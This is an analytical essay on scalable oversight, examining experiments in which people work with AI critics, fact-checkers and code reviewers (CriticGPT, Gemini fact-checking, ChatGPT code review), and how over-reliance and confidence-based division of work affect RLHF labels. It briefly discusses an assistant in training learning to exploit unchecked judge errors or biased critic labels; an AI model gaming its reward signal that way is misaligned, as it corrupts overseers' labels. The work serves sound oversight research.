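Experts rejected only 44% of the planted errors, along with 10% of the sound scores, counting an agreement rating of 1 or 2 out of 5 as a rejection. They rejected 29% of two-point errors, 41% of three-point errors and 55% of four-point errors, the largest possible on the scale. They spotted undeserved criticism less often (40%) than undeserved praise (51%).

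A score that is too low is the closest match to a false criticism. If an editor of critiques rejected true and false criticisms at these rates, a would be 0.9 and f would be 0.6. The critic in the earlier example made 60 true criticisms and 40 false ones, so the editor would remove 6 of the true ones and 16 of the false ones. This would raise the critique's precision from 60% to about 69%, but 24 of the 40 false criticisms would remain.

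The experts revised only 21% of their own ratings where the model's score was a planted error and 17% where it was sound. Dong and colleagues conclude that experts often recognise a bad output without revising their rating. But an expert who rejects a planted score has no reason to change a rating they gave before seeing it, so keeping that rating may well be the right response.

The paper reports that 17% of revised ratings moved towards the planted error, which would be about 11 of the roughly 66 revisions. It compares this with a figure of 16% for helpful revisions, but that figure is a share of all ratings. If the 17% were also a share of all ratings, about 53 of the 66 revisions would have been harmful. The wording supports the smaller number, but the larger one would make this kind of help look much less safe.

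An expert who does nothing in this experiment keeps their own score, so reluctance to act does less damage than it would in a pre-filled critique, where it leaves the model's claim in place.

The planted errors were also ones that people could catch, because the researchers excluded cases that needed knowledge from outside the video or had no clear expert consensus. Detection rates would probably be lower for errors that take specialist knowledge to spot. Because the experts had already scored every video on their own, the experiment can't show whether the model's comments would have stopped them from looking for themselves.

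### When checking is harder than finding

The case for critic models assumes that checking a criticism is easier than finding one. Saunders and colleagues call it a key assumption that judging the help is simpler than judging the original answer. But the usual argument for this, like their example of a bug in a program, covers only true criticisms, and false ones may still be hard to reject. A single failed run can prove that a program has a rare timing error, but no number of successful runs can prove that it has none. An editor who tests such a claim for ten minutes and finds nothing still has to decide whether the claim is false or the test was too weak. People could therefore be good at recognising true criticisms, with a close to 1, and still keep many of the false ones.

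Other criticisms are harder to confirm than to refute. In the 2022 experiment, a labeler used the model's suggestion that the text said nothing about Andrew Birkin moving into a silver bus. A single sentence about the move would refute that criticism, but a labeler can confirm it only by reading the entire text, which is the work the suggestion was meant to save.

Checking may also require knowledge that the person doesn't have, as in the earlier encryption example. In the teaching-video study, a video on meiosis, the cell division that produces eggs and sperm, said that DNA replication happens in a stage called prophase I. It happens earlier, before the division begins. The model identified the error, but all 12 experts had accepted the explanation as essentially correct, and one commented that they didn't know enough to judge.

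Anyone who has read the model's objection can check it in a biology textbook, so suggestions can help a great deal with errors like this. But a rater who doesn't check can't tell this objection from a wrong one stated just as confidently.

Some problems are no easier to judge with a critique. Saunders and colleagues give the example of a plan to deal with climate change. A critic might raise a difficult economic question about it, but if answering that question requires predicting the effects of climate change, the rater is no nearer to a judgement. Their experiment used a much easier task, and it also gave no support to the premise that critiques are easier to judge than answers. If the premise were true, labelers should have agreed more often about which critique was better than about which answer was better, but they agreed about 75% of the time in both cases. This isn't a clean test,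 because people can agree that two criticisms are true and still disagree about which is more useful.

Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*, tested a version of the premise with 32 graduates, most of whom had worked full-time labelling data. The graduates answered multiple-choice questions at several levels, with 64 questions for each subject. At the lowest level, they answered directly. At the next, they first saw two other people's answers and reasoning. Above that, they also saw two critiques of those answers.

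| Subject | Answering directly | With two answers | With two critiques as well | Best majority vote for equal effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English reading | 49% | 58% | 61% | 61% |
| Mathematics | 66% | 83% | 91% | 87% |
| Chinese reading | 72% | 79% | 84% | 84% |
| Puzzles with figures | 65% | 75% | 80% | 78% |
| Civil service reasoning | 70% | 84% | 86% | 85% |

Accuracy rises from left to right, and Wen and colleagues take this as evidence that judging critiques is easier than writing them. However, people at the higher levels also had more of other people's work to draw on. To account for this, the researchers compared each result with a majority vote that took about the same total effort (last column). The lead over the vote is more than about one question only in mathematics, so most of the improvement may come from combining several people's work rather than from critiques being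 easy to judge.

The next tests used output from two Qwen language models instead of other people's work, on questions that the participants found hard. Adding two model-written critiques to two model-written answers changed people's accuracy by +3, +2, +8 and −3 points in the four settings. When people also saw critiques of those critiques, accuracy fell in three of the four settings. With so few questions, these changes could be chance, so they don't prove that further critiques do harm or show that model-written critiques make hard answers easy to judge. In all of these tests people chose from fixed options and didn't have to decide which criticisms on a list were real, so the results have only a limited bearing on that task.

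### What over-reliance costs a team

People can reject wrong suggestions, even if they do it less often than they should. None of these experiments found people accepting everything. The law students caught most of their assistant's errors, CriticGPT's contractors often deleted its comments, and in the 2022 experiment, the share of criticisms that were valid barely changed when people had help.

People without help make mistakes too, so any harm from suggestions has to be measured against those mistakes. Worledge and colleagues examined 92 cases in which a creditor had requested a default judgment. The court had rejected none of the requests, though six had defects serious enough to prevent a judgment. A reviewer with four minutes per case may do little careful checking even without suggestions, so suggestions may not reduce it much.

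A team can also gain overall while relying too much on some wrong suggestions, as the law students did. The teaching experts' average error fell from 0.87 to 0.73 points after they saw the model's genuine scores. That result is weaker evidence, because no group rated the videos twice without help, and the researcher who set the reference scores had seen the model's comments. The improvement was only 0.05 to 0.10 points when measured against the experts' own unassisted consensus.

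The experts also agreed with each other more after seeing the model's scores, which Dong and colleagues count as a benefit. But agreement also rises if people copy the same mistakes. Code reviewers who started from the same automated review commented on the same lines. Having several people check one answer helps partly because they look in different places, and an experiment that scores each person separately won't measure the loss of that variety.

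Reduced searching lowers a team's recall more when the model misses more problems. Suppose people would find 30% of the problems a model misses if they searched as usual, but only 14% after reading its list. With ChatGPT's recall of 42% in the code-review experiment, the team's recall would drop by 0.16 × 0.58, or about 9 percentage points. With a model whose recall is 90%, the drop would be less than 2 points.

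The same arithmetic shows when a team will do worse than a person working alone. If the editor keeps 90% of the model's true criticisms and finds nothing new, the team's recall is 90% of the model's. To match developers who find 50% of the issues unaided, the model would need a recall of at least 56%. ChatGPT's was 42%, so a team that stopped searching would have fallen to about 38%. Over-reliance is therefore most dangerous when people treat a mediocre model as a good one. Tufano and colleagues recommend that developers finish their own inspection before they read a model's review.

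With a better critic, people who don't search for problems themselves miss fewer on average, but they may also find it harder to make themselves search. If nine out of ten searches turn up nothing new, people have little reason to keep searching, and the problems that remain are the ones the model doesn't report. These experiments were too short to show whether that happens. Each developer used at most one ChatGPT review, and the law students worked with their assistant for a few hours. Worledge and colleagues say that weeks or months of use might lead people to rely on the assistant too much or too little, and they are planning a year-long study with the court.

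## Whether better critiques lead to better judgements

A rater in RLHF decides which answer is better, or how good an answer is. A critique helps the rater only if it makes that judgement more accurate, yet most team experiments score the critiques themselves. For most of their paper, McAleese and colleagues assume that catching more problems leads raters to give better labels (the scores and choices that developers use to train a model), and that better labels produce a better model. They tested the first assumption on competition programming, with poor results, and did not test the second.

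People judge better with some kinds of help. The law students in the last section reached more accurate verdicts with an assistant, and Jain and colleagues found the same for fact-checkers. But those assistants worked on the question the person had to answer. A critic only lists faults, and the rater still has to decide how those faults affect the verdict.

### Why a longer critique may not help

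Suppose a rater has to pick the correct program from a pair, has no opinion of their own, and sees a critique of each program. Let q be the probability that the critique of the faulty program convinces the rater of a serious bug, and let h be the probability that the critique of the correct program does. The rater rejects whichever program seems to have a serious bug, and guesses if both or neither do. Then

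accuracy = q·(1 − h) + ½·[q·h + (1 − q)·(1 − h)] = ½ + (q − h)/2

If q is 0.6 and h is 0.35, the rater is right 62.5% of the time. A shorter critique that lowers both numbers by 0.1 leaves accuracy unchanged. If an editor removes enough false claims to lower h to 0.25 and leaves q at 0.6, accuracy rises to 67.5%. Greater coverage helps only if it raises q by more than it raises h.

This model is crude because real raters have opinions and weigh one bug against another, but it reveals a gap in the main CriticGPT results. Both test sets consist of code with known bugs, so they measure how often a critique catches the fault in a bad answer, but not how often a critique turns a rater against a good answer.

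### Choosing between two programs

McAleese and colleagues measured judgements directly, using problems like those in programming contests. These problems come with tests, so the researchers knew which solutions were correct. They had ChatGPT generate many solutions to hard problems and collected pairs in which one passed the tests and the other failed. They then generated a critique of each solution and showed the critiques to contractors, who had 20 minutes to pick the correct program without running any code.

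The critiques did not help significantly. The researchers' graph shows a small improvement, which could easily be chance. Contractors did much worse on the harder problems, so there was plenty of room for a critic to help.

The researchers suspect that the problem was how much computation ChatGPT and the critic each used. If ChatGPT solves a problem in 2% of attempts, it needs about 114 attempts for a 90% chance of at least one correct solution. The critic had only one attempt per critique to find a mistake in a program for a problem that ChatGPT itself nearly always gets wrong. The researchers did little to test whether a critic with more computation would have done better.

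The experiment also used an early critic, without the search procedure that made CriticGPT's later critiques more comprehensive. Contractors in the main study took longer and could run the code. So the result doesn't show that the final CriticGPT would have failed under better conditions. Still, this is the only experiment in the study that compares people's verdicts with answers known to be right. The positive results all come from less direct measures.

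McAleese and colleagues expected this kind of test to become more informative as critics improved. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) ran a similar test with newer models in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, but the judges were models too. A weaker model labelled a stronger model's answer to a contest problem or a logic puzzle as correct or incorrect. Compared with a baseline in which only the model that wrote the answer argued about it, adding a critic improved the labels in three of five pairings of models, by 7 to 16 points of F1 averaged over correct and incorrect answers.

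In those three pairings, the rate at which judges accepted incorrect answers fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, and a single critique gave most of the benefit. In the other two, the critic was about as good as the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the labels didn't improve. That fits the explanation for CriticGPT's failure, since a critic that can't detect a bug can't help a judge find it. These results are good evidence that critiques can improve labels on contest problems, but they don't show that a person with 20 minutes would benefit as much.

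### Choosing between two summaries

Saunders and colleagues also started with comparisons. They wanted to show that one person with critiques would choose the better of two answers more accurately than one person without them. Since no test suite exists for summaries, they treated the judgements of groups of five unassisted people as correct.

Human-written critiques made people significantly more accurate by this standard, while model-written critiques gave small gains that were within noise. The researchers saw people make comparisons faster with help, but measuring any effect took much more labelling than they had expected, and they dropped the task.

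The result with human-written critiques shows that a critique can improve a judgement, at least when it is good enough. The gain from human critiques was significant and the gain from the model's was within noise, but the two gains may not differ significantly from each other. So the results don't establish that the model's critiques failed because they were worse, although labelers found them helpful less often than human ones. The human critics and the groups of five may also have noticed the same things, which would draw people who read those critiques towards the groups' verdicts, right or wrong.

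The standard is biased against critics. Critiques are most valuable when they reveal flaws that all five people missed, but in those cases the assisted rater's better choice counts as a mistake.

Saunders and colleagues switched to critique writing, but argued that their main experiment had still shown that help improves labels of whether a summary is flawed. Labelers with help did find more of the planted flaws, which supports this claim. The claim is weaker for ordinary summaries, because nobody established whether the extra criticisms were deserved.

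The same paper includes a simple test of whether critiques could serve as a training signal. The test takes the paper's procedure, which keeps the summary that drew the least severe criticism, and applies it to larger sets of summaries. If the signal is reliable, the chosen summary should get better as the number of candidates grows. Choosing from four was better than choosing from two, but choosing from eight may have been worse than choosing from four. The results are noisy, but a decline would make sense because a larger pool is more likely to include a bad summary whose flaw the critic fails to describe. The procedure selects for such summaries, and reinforcement learning does so much more strongly.

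### A second look at "flawless" answers

The most encouraging evidence about labels comes from real training data. McAleese and colleagues had CriticGPT critique a large set of ChatGPT answers, most of them not code, that a first rater had called "flawless". When a critique reported a problem, a contractor reviewed the answer alongside the critique. In 24% of these cases, the contractor agreed that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. When a second contractor re-rated "flawless" answers without critiques, the rating was similarly poor only 6% of the time.

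The first group contained only answers that CriticGPT had flagged, which were presumably worse on average, so the results don't show that critiques made reviewers four times as good at finding problems. If CriticGPT had flagged a quarter of all the answers, and that quarter included every problem that a second rater would notice unaided, selection alone would raise the rate from 6% to 24%.

More likely, both selection and help played a part. Here is one set of invented numbers that fits the published rates:

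| | Share of reviews that find a substantial problem |
|---|---|
| All "flawless" answers, no critique (10% have a problem, reviewers notice 60% of them) | 6% |
| Flagged answers, no critique (27% have a problem, reviewers notice 60% of them) | 16% |
| Flagged answers, with critique (27% have a problem, reviewers notice 90% of them) | 24% |

In this example, selection accounts for 10 of the 18 points and the critique's help for the other 8. Separating the two effects requires the middle row, which the researchers could have measured by giving some reviewers the flagged answers without the critiques. Some of the 24% may also come from reviewers agreeing with false criticisms, since nobody knew which of these answers were really flawed.

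A critic that picks out the answers most in need of a second look can improve a laboratory's labels even if it doesn't make the reviewer more skilled. The researchers found that they could improve this selection by starting with the critiques their reward model scored highest, which caught more problems and reduced hallucinations.

Reviewers confirmed a substantial problem in 24% of the flagged answers but not in the other 76%. A laboratory that lowered an answer's score whenever CriticGPT flagged a problem would therefore have made many labels worse. A person is needed here to decide whether each flagged problem matters.

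### Talking to an unreliable model

A more optimistic result comes from an experiment at Anthropic that didn't involve critiques. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) asked people to answer multiple-choice questions while chatting with a model that often made mistakes. The questions came from MMLU, a collection of exam questions that often require specialist knowledge, and QuALITY, which tests understanding of stories about 5,000 words long. Participants had five minutes per QuALITY question, not enough to read the story, but the model had the full text.

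| Correct answers | MMLU | QuALITY |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, asked directly | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Model alone, best method tried | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| Person talking with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Four such people, by weighted vote | 78.0% | 86.0% |

People with the model achieved complementarity in judgements that were plainly right or wrong, beating both the unassisted person and the best model-only method by a wide margin. The experiment was small, with 100 questions per condition and four people per task. The researchers excluded one participant from each task who did far better alone than the others, and better than the model. They acknowledge that this made it harder to observe cases where the model doesn't help.

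Participants who conversed with the model could question it as they chose. A rater with a written critique can't, and this difference probably matters. On MMLU, participants averaged about 11 turns per question. Some asked about each option separately, restarting the chat each time to see whether the model stayed consistent. On QuALITY, they asked for quotations and looked them up in the story. McAleese and colleagues concede that a single critique may be substantially weaker than a procedure that lets the model explain a problem over several steps.

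The conversations may also have mattered less than they seem to. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, reanalysed the data and suggest that people could have achieved some of the gain on MMLU by answering the questions they knew and accepting the model's answers to the rest. They found that people who went beyond one turn of conversation were less likely to be right. That doesn't prove that talking did harm, because people presumably talk longer about questions they find hard.

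A rough calculation supports the suggestion. Someone who knows 43% of the answers and guesses among four options on the rest will score 57%, as the unassisted participants did. If they instead accept the model's direct answers on the rest, and 57% of those are right, they will score 0.43 + 0.57 × 0.57, or about 75.5%. The actual teams scored 75.4%. The same calculation for QuALITY gives 72%, below the actual 76.8%, so checking quotations may have helped somewhat there. The calculation favors the strategy of accepting the model's answers, because it assumes that people know exactly which questions they can answer, and that the model does as well on the questions they find hard as on the others.

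If this is right, the gain depended on people knowing things the model didn't. Recchia and colleagues point out that this advantage shrinks as models improve. In their first study, 192 people answered specialist questions that GPT-4 got right 75% of the time. Half read the model's arguments for both possible answers before chatting with it. These arguments improved accuracy where the model was wrong, but gave no overall advantage. In the second study, people researched GPT-4's longer answers online, and some also had its guidance on how to check its claims. The guidance gave no overall advantage either. Both groups became more confident in the model's answers after their research, even when the answers were wrong.

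Confidence also exceeded accuracy in the earlier experiment. On MMLU, participants' average confidence rose from 54% to 80% with the model's help. The weighted vote reached the maximum confidence, 99%, on 84 questions, but only 81% of those answers were correct. A laboratory that treats confident labels as reliable would let many of these errors into its training data.

### Training a model on the labels

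Even if critiques make labels more accurate, the model trained on them may not be better. McAleese and colleagues say the ideal test would be to run RLHF with and without critiques for the raters, then compare the quality of the code the two models write. To find the best balance between missed bugs and false alarms, a laboratory would have to repeat this process for each setting of the critic. The researchers judged this too expensive.

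They also give a reason to doubt their own assumption. Critics may remove some human biases but add new ones, and consistent biases in the labels could make RLHF less effective. Random mistakes are less dangerous, because a reward model trained on enough labels will mostly average them out.

CriticGPT's criticism of code that opened a file only for reading illustrates how this could happen. Suppose that unassisted raters choose the wrong answer 20% of the time, at random. A critic reduces their error rate to 10% in 95% of comparisons. In the other 5%, where read-only access matters, the critic always flags it as a flaw and leads raters to the wrong answer 70% of the time. The overall error rate falls from 20% to 13% (0.95 × 10% + 0.05 × 70%). A reward model trained on the old labels would have learned the right preference about file access, even though those labels contain more mistakes.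 One trained on the new labels will learn to prefer programs that open files with write access they don't need, and the assistant will learn to write them.

A shared critique might lead raters to make the same mistakes. *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026) reports a trial in which four people rated a conference submission based on the same AI-written critique. They gave it 5, 5, 5 and 6, while the original reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. The paper raises the possibility that the critique anchored their ratings. With one submission and four raters, the trial can only illustrate the problem. But if several raters see the same critique, their agreement is weaker evidence that they are right.

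Experiments with model judges also give reason for caution. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) trains models against different judges and finds that the judge with the highest accuracy on a fixed test need not produce the best model. In one run, a model trained against a specially trained judge reached a reference rating of 803 and then fell to 501, by which point a model trained against the off-the-shelf version of that judge was at 542. Training the judge did often help. When the judges gave their verdicts without reasoning first, for example, the specially trained judge produced the better model throughout. But accuracy on a fixed set of answers can't guarantee a good reward signal, because the model under training keeps producing new answers.

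It is unclear whether anyone has run the ideal test since 2024. OpenAI announced that it was starting to put such critics into its rating process, but the announcement gave no results for models trained on the new labels. In a related experiment, *RLTHF* (2025) found that models trained on AI labels plus human labels for a chosen 6–7% of cases beat models trained on human labels alone. However, nobody in that experiment rated answers with the help of a critique, and the judge was another model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which may have favoured whatever AI labels reward. The experiment still suggests that a small version of the ideal test is affordable. Researchers could give critiques to a random half of the raters, train a model on each half's labels, and score both models' programs with test suites that neither the raters nor the critic had seen.

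## Whether the result depends on how the work is divided

CriticGPT's contractors started from the model's full critique and edited it. They could instead have written their own critiques before seeing the model's, or edited only the criticisms with low model confidence. If these arrangements give different results, some of the disputed findings, such as people adding few problems of their own, may be due to the pre-filled critique and may not apply to teams in general.

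The best evidence that it matters how the work is divided comes from the fact-checking study by Jain and colleagues, in which assisted raters outperformed the model only when the model handled the cases it was confident about. But these raters judged whether single sentences were accurate, so applying the result to written critiques is an inference.

### Giving people the uncertain cases

The study used 1,918 sentences from answers that Google's Gemini had given to real users in late 2023 and early 2024. Three specially trained raters judged each sentence accurate or inaccurate, and the researchers treated the majority view as correct.

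The AI rater was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro trained on human demonstrations of fact-checking. It split each sentence into claims, searched the web, picked out quotations, reasoned about each claim and gave an overall verdict. The researchers ran it 50 times on each sentence and discarded runs with formatting errors, which left about 33. The most common verdict became the AI's rating, and the share of runs with that verdict became its confidence. For example, 24 "accurate" verdicts in 33 runs would give a confidence of 0.73. This measure was fairly well calibrated, in that the AI was right more often when its confidence was higher.

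The human raters came from Prolific, a website where researchers recruit paid participants, and had no particular skill at fact-checking. In the first wave, 475 people worked without help. Individually they were right 75.1% of the time, and a majority vote of five or six people was right 80.6% of the time. (An appendix gives 84.7% for the vote, but either figure is below the AI's 87.7%.)

Jain and colleagues then used the AI's rating when its confidence was above 0.62 and the human majority vote otherwise. They used the human vote for 280 sentences, about 15% of the total. The counts below are calculated from the published percentages.

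| AI's confidence | Sentences | AI correct | Human vote correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 0.62 | 1,638 | 1,513 (92%) | not used |
| 0.62 or below | 280 | 169 (60.5%) | 200 (71.3%) |

The AI alone gets 1,513 + 169 = 1,682 sentences right, or 87.7%. The combination gets 1,513 + 200 = 1,713 right, or 89.3%. In general,

gain over the AI = share of cases handed over × (people's accuracy there − AI's accuracy there)

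which here is 0.146 × 10.8, or 1.6 percentage points. People were worse than the AI overall, but that doesn't matter for the gain. They only had to be better on the sentences they received.

This is complementarity in the strict sense. The gain comes from people and the AI making different mistakes, and from a confidence score that shows roughly where the AI's mistakes are. It can't come from the AI helping people or from people correcting the AI, because nobody in this first version saw the AI's output. The meta-analysis that found teams doing worse than a stronger AI doesn't contradict this, because in nearly all of its systems a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output.

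The researchers chose the threshold of 0.62 using the same sentences on which they report the gain, which inflates the gain. I expect the bias to be small, because a range of thresholds below 0.74 also gave better results than the AI, and new human ratings of the same sentences also showed a gain at 0.62. Testing the threshold on new sentences would be better.

A larger limitation is that nobody checks the AI when it is confident. It got about 125 of the 1,638 high-confidence sentences wrong, and these errors make up around 60% of the combination's remaining errors. In RLHF, an assistant could learn to exploit them, however well people do on the other 280 sentences.

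### Showing people the evidence without the verdict

In the second wave, Jain and colleagues tested whether the AI could help people with the uncertain sentences, even though it was worse at them than the people were. They ran ten conditions with separate groups of raters, averaging 72 people each. One group had no help. The other nine saw different parts of the AI's work:

- One group saw only the search queries and their results.
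- One saw the search results and the quotations that the AI had selected as evidence.
- Six saw various combinations of the AI's reasoning, verdicts and confidence.
- One saw a "debate", two full write-ups that argued for opposite verdicts.

Only the search results with quotations made people significantly more accurate on the 280 sentences. The table shows why fuller help did not.

| Shown to raters | All 280 sentences | AI's verdict right | AI's verdict wrong |
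|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quotations | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| The same, with reasoning and verdicts | 69.8% | 86% | about 45% (calculated) |

People who saw the AI's reasoning and verdicts did very well when the AI was right and worse than chance when it was wrong. The quotations helped when the AI was right and did no measurable harm when it was wrong. They may even have been useful when the AI misread them, since a person can still draw the right conclusion from them.

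The researchers found significant over-reliance in three conditions, all of which combined a verdict with reasoning, a confidence score or both. A verdict shown by itself also lowered accuracy when it was wrong, though not quite significantly, so a bare label may mislead people too. The debate caused no over-reliance, but it also didn't help people when the AI was right. Raters who read the debate scored 64.9% overall, slightly below those with no help. They had twice as much text to read as any other group, and the AI had no training in arguing both sides, so a better debate might help more.

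Raters relied too much on the assistant even though the instructions told them to be critical of it and its output carried several notices that it could be misleading. Paying for accuracy didn't prevent this either. In a further experiment, raters could double their hourly pay by getting at least 80% of their ratings right. Unassisted raters with this bonus improved from 61% to 67% on the sentences the AI got wrong, which suggests that they tried harder. But raters who saw the AI's reasoning and verdicts still did significantly worse on those sentences than unassisted raters. Jain and colleagues warn against a future in which raters accept the AI's output uncritically, and these results suggest that asking or paying people to be careful won't be enough to avoid it.

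The best kind of help also depends on which cases people receive. Reasoning and verdicts raised people's accuracy by about 15 points where the AI was right and lowered it by about 16 where it was wrong. Quotations raised it by 8 points where the AI was right and 2.5 where it was wrong. If those effects were the same for all sentences, reasoning and verdicts would help more than quotations wherever the AI was right more than about 74% of the time. Over all 1,918 sentences, they would raise accuracy by about 11 points, compared with about 7 for quotations. On the 280 uncertain sentences, quotations would help more. A laboratory that tested both on its whole data set could therefore choose the wrong one for the cases people handle.

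Three years earlier, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, found a similar pattern with 80 crowdworkers. Each person judged 20 claims that other people had written, based on Wikipedia, to be hard to verify. For each claim, ChatGPT, then running GPT-3.5, read ten retrieved paragraphs and explained whether the claim was true. Its verdicts were right 78% of the time.

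| Shown to people | ChatGPT right | ChatGPT wrong | All claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the claim | 61% | 49% | 59% |
| Retrieved paragraphs | 79% | 54% | 73% |
| ChatGPT's explanation | 87% | 35% | 74% |
| Explanations for both sides | 73% | 56% | about 69% (calculated) |
| Paragraphs and explanation | 87% | 43% | about 77% (calculated) |

People were about equally accurate with the explanation as with the source paragraphs, and took one minute per claim instead of two and a half. But when the explanation was wrong, they were less accurate than people with no help. Adding the paragraphs to the explanation did not clearly fix this, even though people spent as long on each claim as they did with the paragraphs alone. The experiment was small enough that the gap between 43% and 54% could be noise, so it only weakly suggests that the verdict itself lowers accuracy.

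None of these arrangements beat ChatGPT alone, which scored 78%. People given the retrieved paragraphs avoided most of the over-reliance but still scored 5 points lower. Withholding the verdict made people more independent, but that independence led to better results than the model's only when the later study divided the work by confidence.

### Raters who have had practice

Jain and colleagues report that their best result, 91.3%, came from combining the AI's confident ratings with a majority vote of people who saw the quotations. On the 280 uncertain sentences, that vote was right 84.5% of the time, compared with 71.3% for the unassisted vote in the first wave.

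The quotations may not account for the whole difference, because the raters had also changed. The researchers needed many ratings per sentence, so they opened this run to everyone who had taken part before. In a third wave, also drawn from this more practised pool, unassisted people were individually right 82.7% of the time on the full set, up from 75.1% in the first wave. Combining raters' votes with the AI's confident ratings gave 90.3% when the raters had no help and 90.5% when they had the quotations. Practice alone could therefore account for about half of the two-point improvement from 89.3% to 91.3%, and perhaps more, since the third wave had fewer votes per sentence. The cleanest estimate of the quotations' effect on inexperienced raters is still the six-point gain in the second wave, where separate groups worked at the same time.

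For the practised raters, the quotations no longer made a significant difference. The AI's full output, with reasoning, verdicts and confidence, now lowered individual accuracy on the uncertain sentences from 74.1% to 70.0%. That makes sense if practice teaches people to find the evidence themselves. They would then have fewer errors for the AI to correct and more right answers that it could lead them to change.

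Jain and colleagues call complementarity a moving target for this reason. The change happened over a few waves of an experiment in which people worked an hour or two at a time. CriticGPT's contractors may have been more like the practised raters than the newcomers, though the finding may not apply to people who review code and have far more time for each task. But a laboratory that tests an arrangement on new raters should probably test it again a few months later.

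### From verdicts to lists of criticisms

A fact-checking model gives a verdict on every sentence, so it has a confidence score for every sentence. A critic model has scores only for the problems it lists, which can show which criticisms are doubtful but not where it missed something. Confidence scores could therefore direct a person to likely false claims much more easily than to missed problems.

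A developer could have the critic write many critiques of the same answer and count how often each criticism recurs, much as the fact-checking study counted verdicts. The criticisms that recur most often would go straight into the final critique, and a person would edit only the others.

The invented editor from earlier sections can illustrate the difference. This editor keeps 90% of the true criticisms they check and 40% of the false ones, and finds 4 of the missed problems. Suppose the model is confident about half its list, and that half contains 45 true criticisms and 5 false ones.

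| | True criticisms | False criticisms | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| Editor checks the whole list | 58 | 16 | 58% |
| Editor checks only the doubtful half | 62.5 | 19 | 62.5% |

A team of the same person and the same critic has lower recall than the model alone in one arrangement and higher recall in the other. In the arrangement with higher recall, the editor cannot delete true criticisms that the model made with high confidence, and only three more false ones get through. The editor also has half as much to check, which leaves time to look for missed problems.

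The advantage is fragile. People probably also find doubtful criticisms harder to judge, and if the editor kept fewer than 73% of the true ones among them, the team's recall would drop below the model's again. The idea also fails if the critic gives high scores to wrong criticisms. In the 2022 summary experiment, the model scored its correct suggestion about the silver bus far higher than its mistaken one about the charity, but a few examples like this don't show that a score is calibrated.

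The other lesson from fact-checking is to show evidence and withhold the verdict. This is harder to apply to critique because a criticism is itself a verdict. For code, a critic could show the result of a test instead. In the file-path example, it could run the function on "/safedir_old/secrets.txt" and show that the file opens, leaving the person to say what is wrong. This should reduce false criticisms a good deal, since it is hard to produce a failing run for a bug that doesn't exist. It would help less with problems that no short test reveals, such as misleading documentation, and some people would not understand the failing run. The critique experiments of 2022 and 2024 always showed people the criticism, so they provide no evidence on whether withholding it would help.

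### Checking only what the model flags

Some projects narrow the person's job to save time. In *Counsel*, Pisupati, Broomfield and colleagues (2026) collected human judgements of critiques of AI agents, which are models that carry out a task in many steps. The agents handled customer-service requests or analysed data, and other models checked each step for errors. Three data scientists with over ten years' experience then gave each flagged step one of three labels: the critique was right, it identified the right location but its reasoning was poor, or the model shouldn't have flagged the step.

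People reviewed an agent's run only if a model had flagged at least one error in it. Each review took about 20 minutes for a customer-service run and 30 for a data-analysis run. Looking for errors from scratch would have taken longer, and Pisupati and colleagues acknowledge that their design puts precision ahead of recall. Since people only label what the model flagged, s is zero by design, and the team's recall is a·r, which can match but not exceed the model's. An experiment with this design can't be evidence that people have nothing to add, because they had no way to report errors the model missed.

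It does offer a good measure of what there is to fix. The annotators agreed with the best model on the location of an error about 88% of the time, but on the reasoning only about 65%. So of every 100 flags, roughly 12 were false alarms and 23 pointed to a real error but explained it badly. An editor who can only keep or delete those 23 must either misinform readers of the critique or lose real errors. CriticGPT's comment on the path check had a similar flaw, since it gave a correct warning but an incomplete fix, and CriticGPT's contractors seldom reworded anything.

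The annotators also had information that the models lacked. Each model received the agent's run only up to the step it was judging, while the annotators saw the whole run. A step that looks like a mistake may turn out to be sensible preparation for a later one. Complementarity requires the person and the model to make different errors, and giving the person more information is another way to create that difference, even if the person is no cleverer than the model.

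### Who goes first

*Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance* (Aðalsteinsson, Magnússon and colleagues, 2025) compared two ways of using an assistant built on OpenAI's o4-mini at WirelessCar, a Swedish company that makes software for connected vehicles. Ten developers each reviewed two sets of code changes from the company's own projects. For one set, the assistant gave them a summary and a list of concerns before they started. For the other, they reviewed the code in their usual way and could ask the assistant questions. The researchers included the second mode partly because the 2024 code-review experiment had suggested that highlighted lines draw people away from the rest of the code.

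Most developers preferred to get the review first, especially for large changes or unfamiliar code. Some said they would rather ask questions when they knew the code well. But one developer said that with the suggestions in front of them "maybe I could miss something else", which is the problem the second mode was meant to avoid. The same developer proposed a third order, in which the person looks for issues first and then asks the assistant whether there are any more.

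Aðalsteinsson and colleagues relied on interviews and observation and did not count the bugs that people found. The preference for a review up front is good evidence of what developers will agree to use, but little evidence of which order produces better reviews. People like having a list because it saves them the effort of searching, and that same saving might lower s.

In the third order, developers would finish their own review and then add ChatGPT's correct points. The 2024 experiment gives a rough estimate of the possible benefit. ChatGPT's reviews listed 42% of the injected issues, and developers found 50% with or without those reviews. If ChatGPT had found only issues that the developers also found on their own, the third order would still have yielded 50%. If the two had found issues independently, it would have yielded 1 − 0.5 × 0.58, or 71%. The true figure probably lies in between.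 This order requires time for a full unaided review and for going through the model's list, which may be why people prefer the other order.

*Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment that tested one version of "person first" at the 2025 meeting of ICLR, a major machine-learning conference. The researchers randomly assigned papers to three groups, in which none, half or all of the reviews would get feedback from a model. Of about 45,000 reviews, 18,946 received it. An hour after a reviewer submitted a review, a system of five models, all based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, posted three or four comments that only the reviewer and the organisers could see. The reviewer could then revise the review or ignore the comments.

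The system commented on vague criticisms, questions the paper already answered, and rude remarks. The researchers designed it not to suggest new criticisms. In one case, a reviewer asked how a method performed on Llama, a family of language models. The feedback pointed to a table with results for Llama 2, and the reviewer changed the question to ask about Llama 3 on a particular data set.

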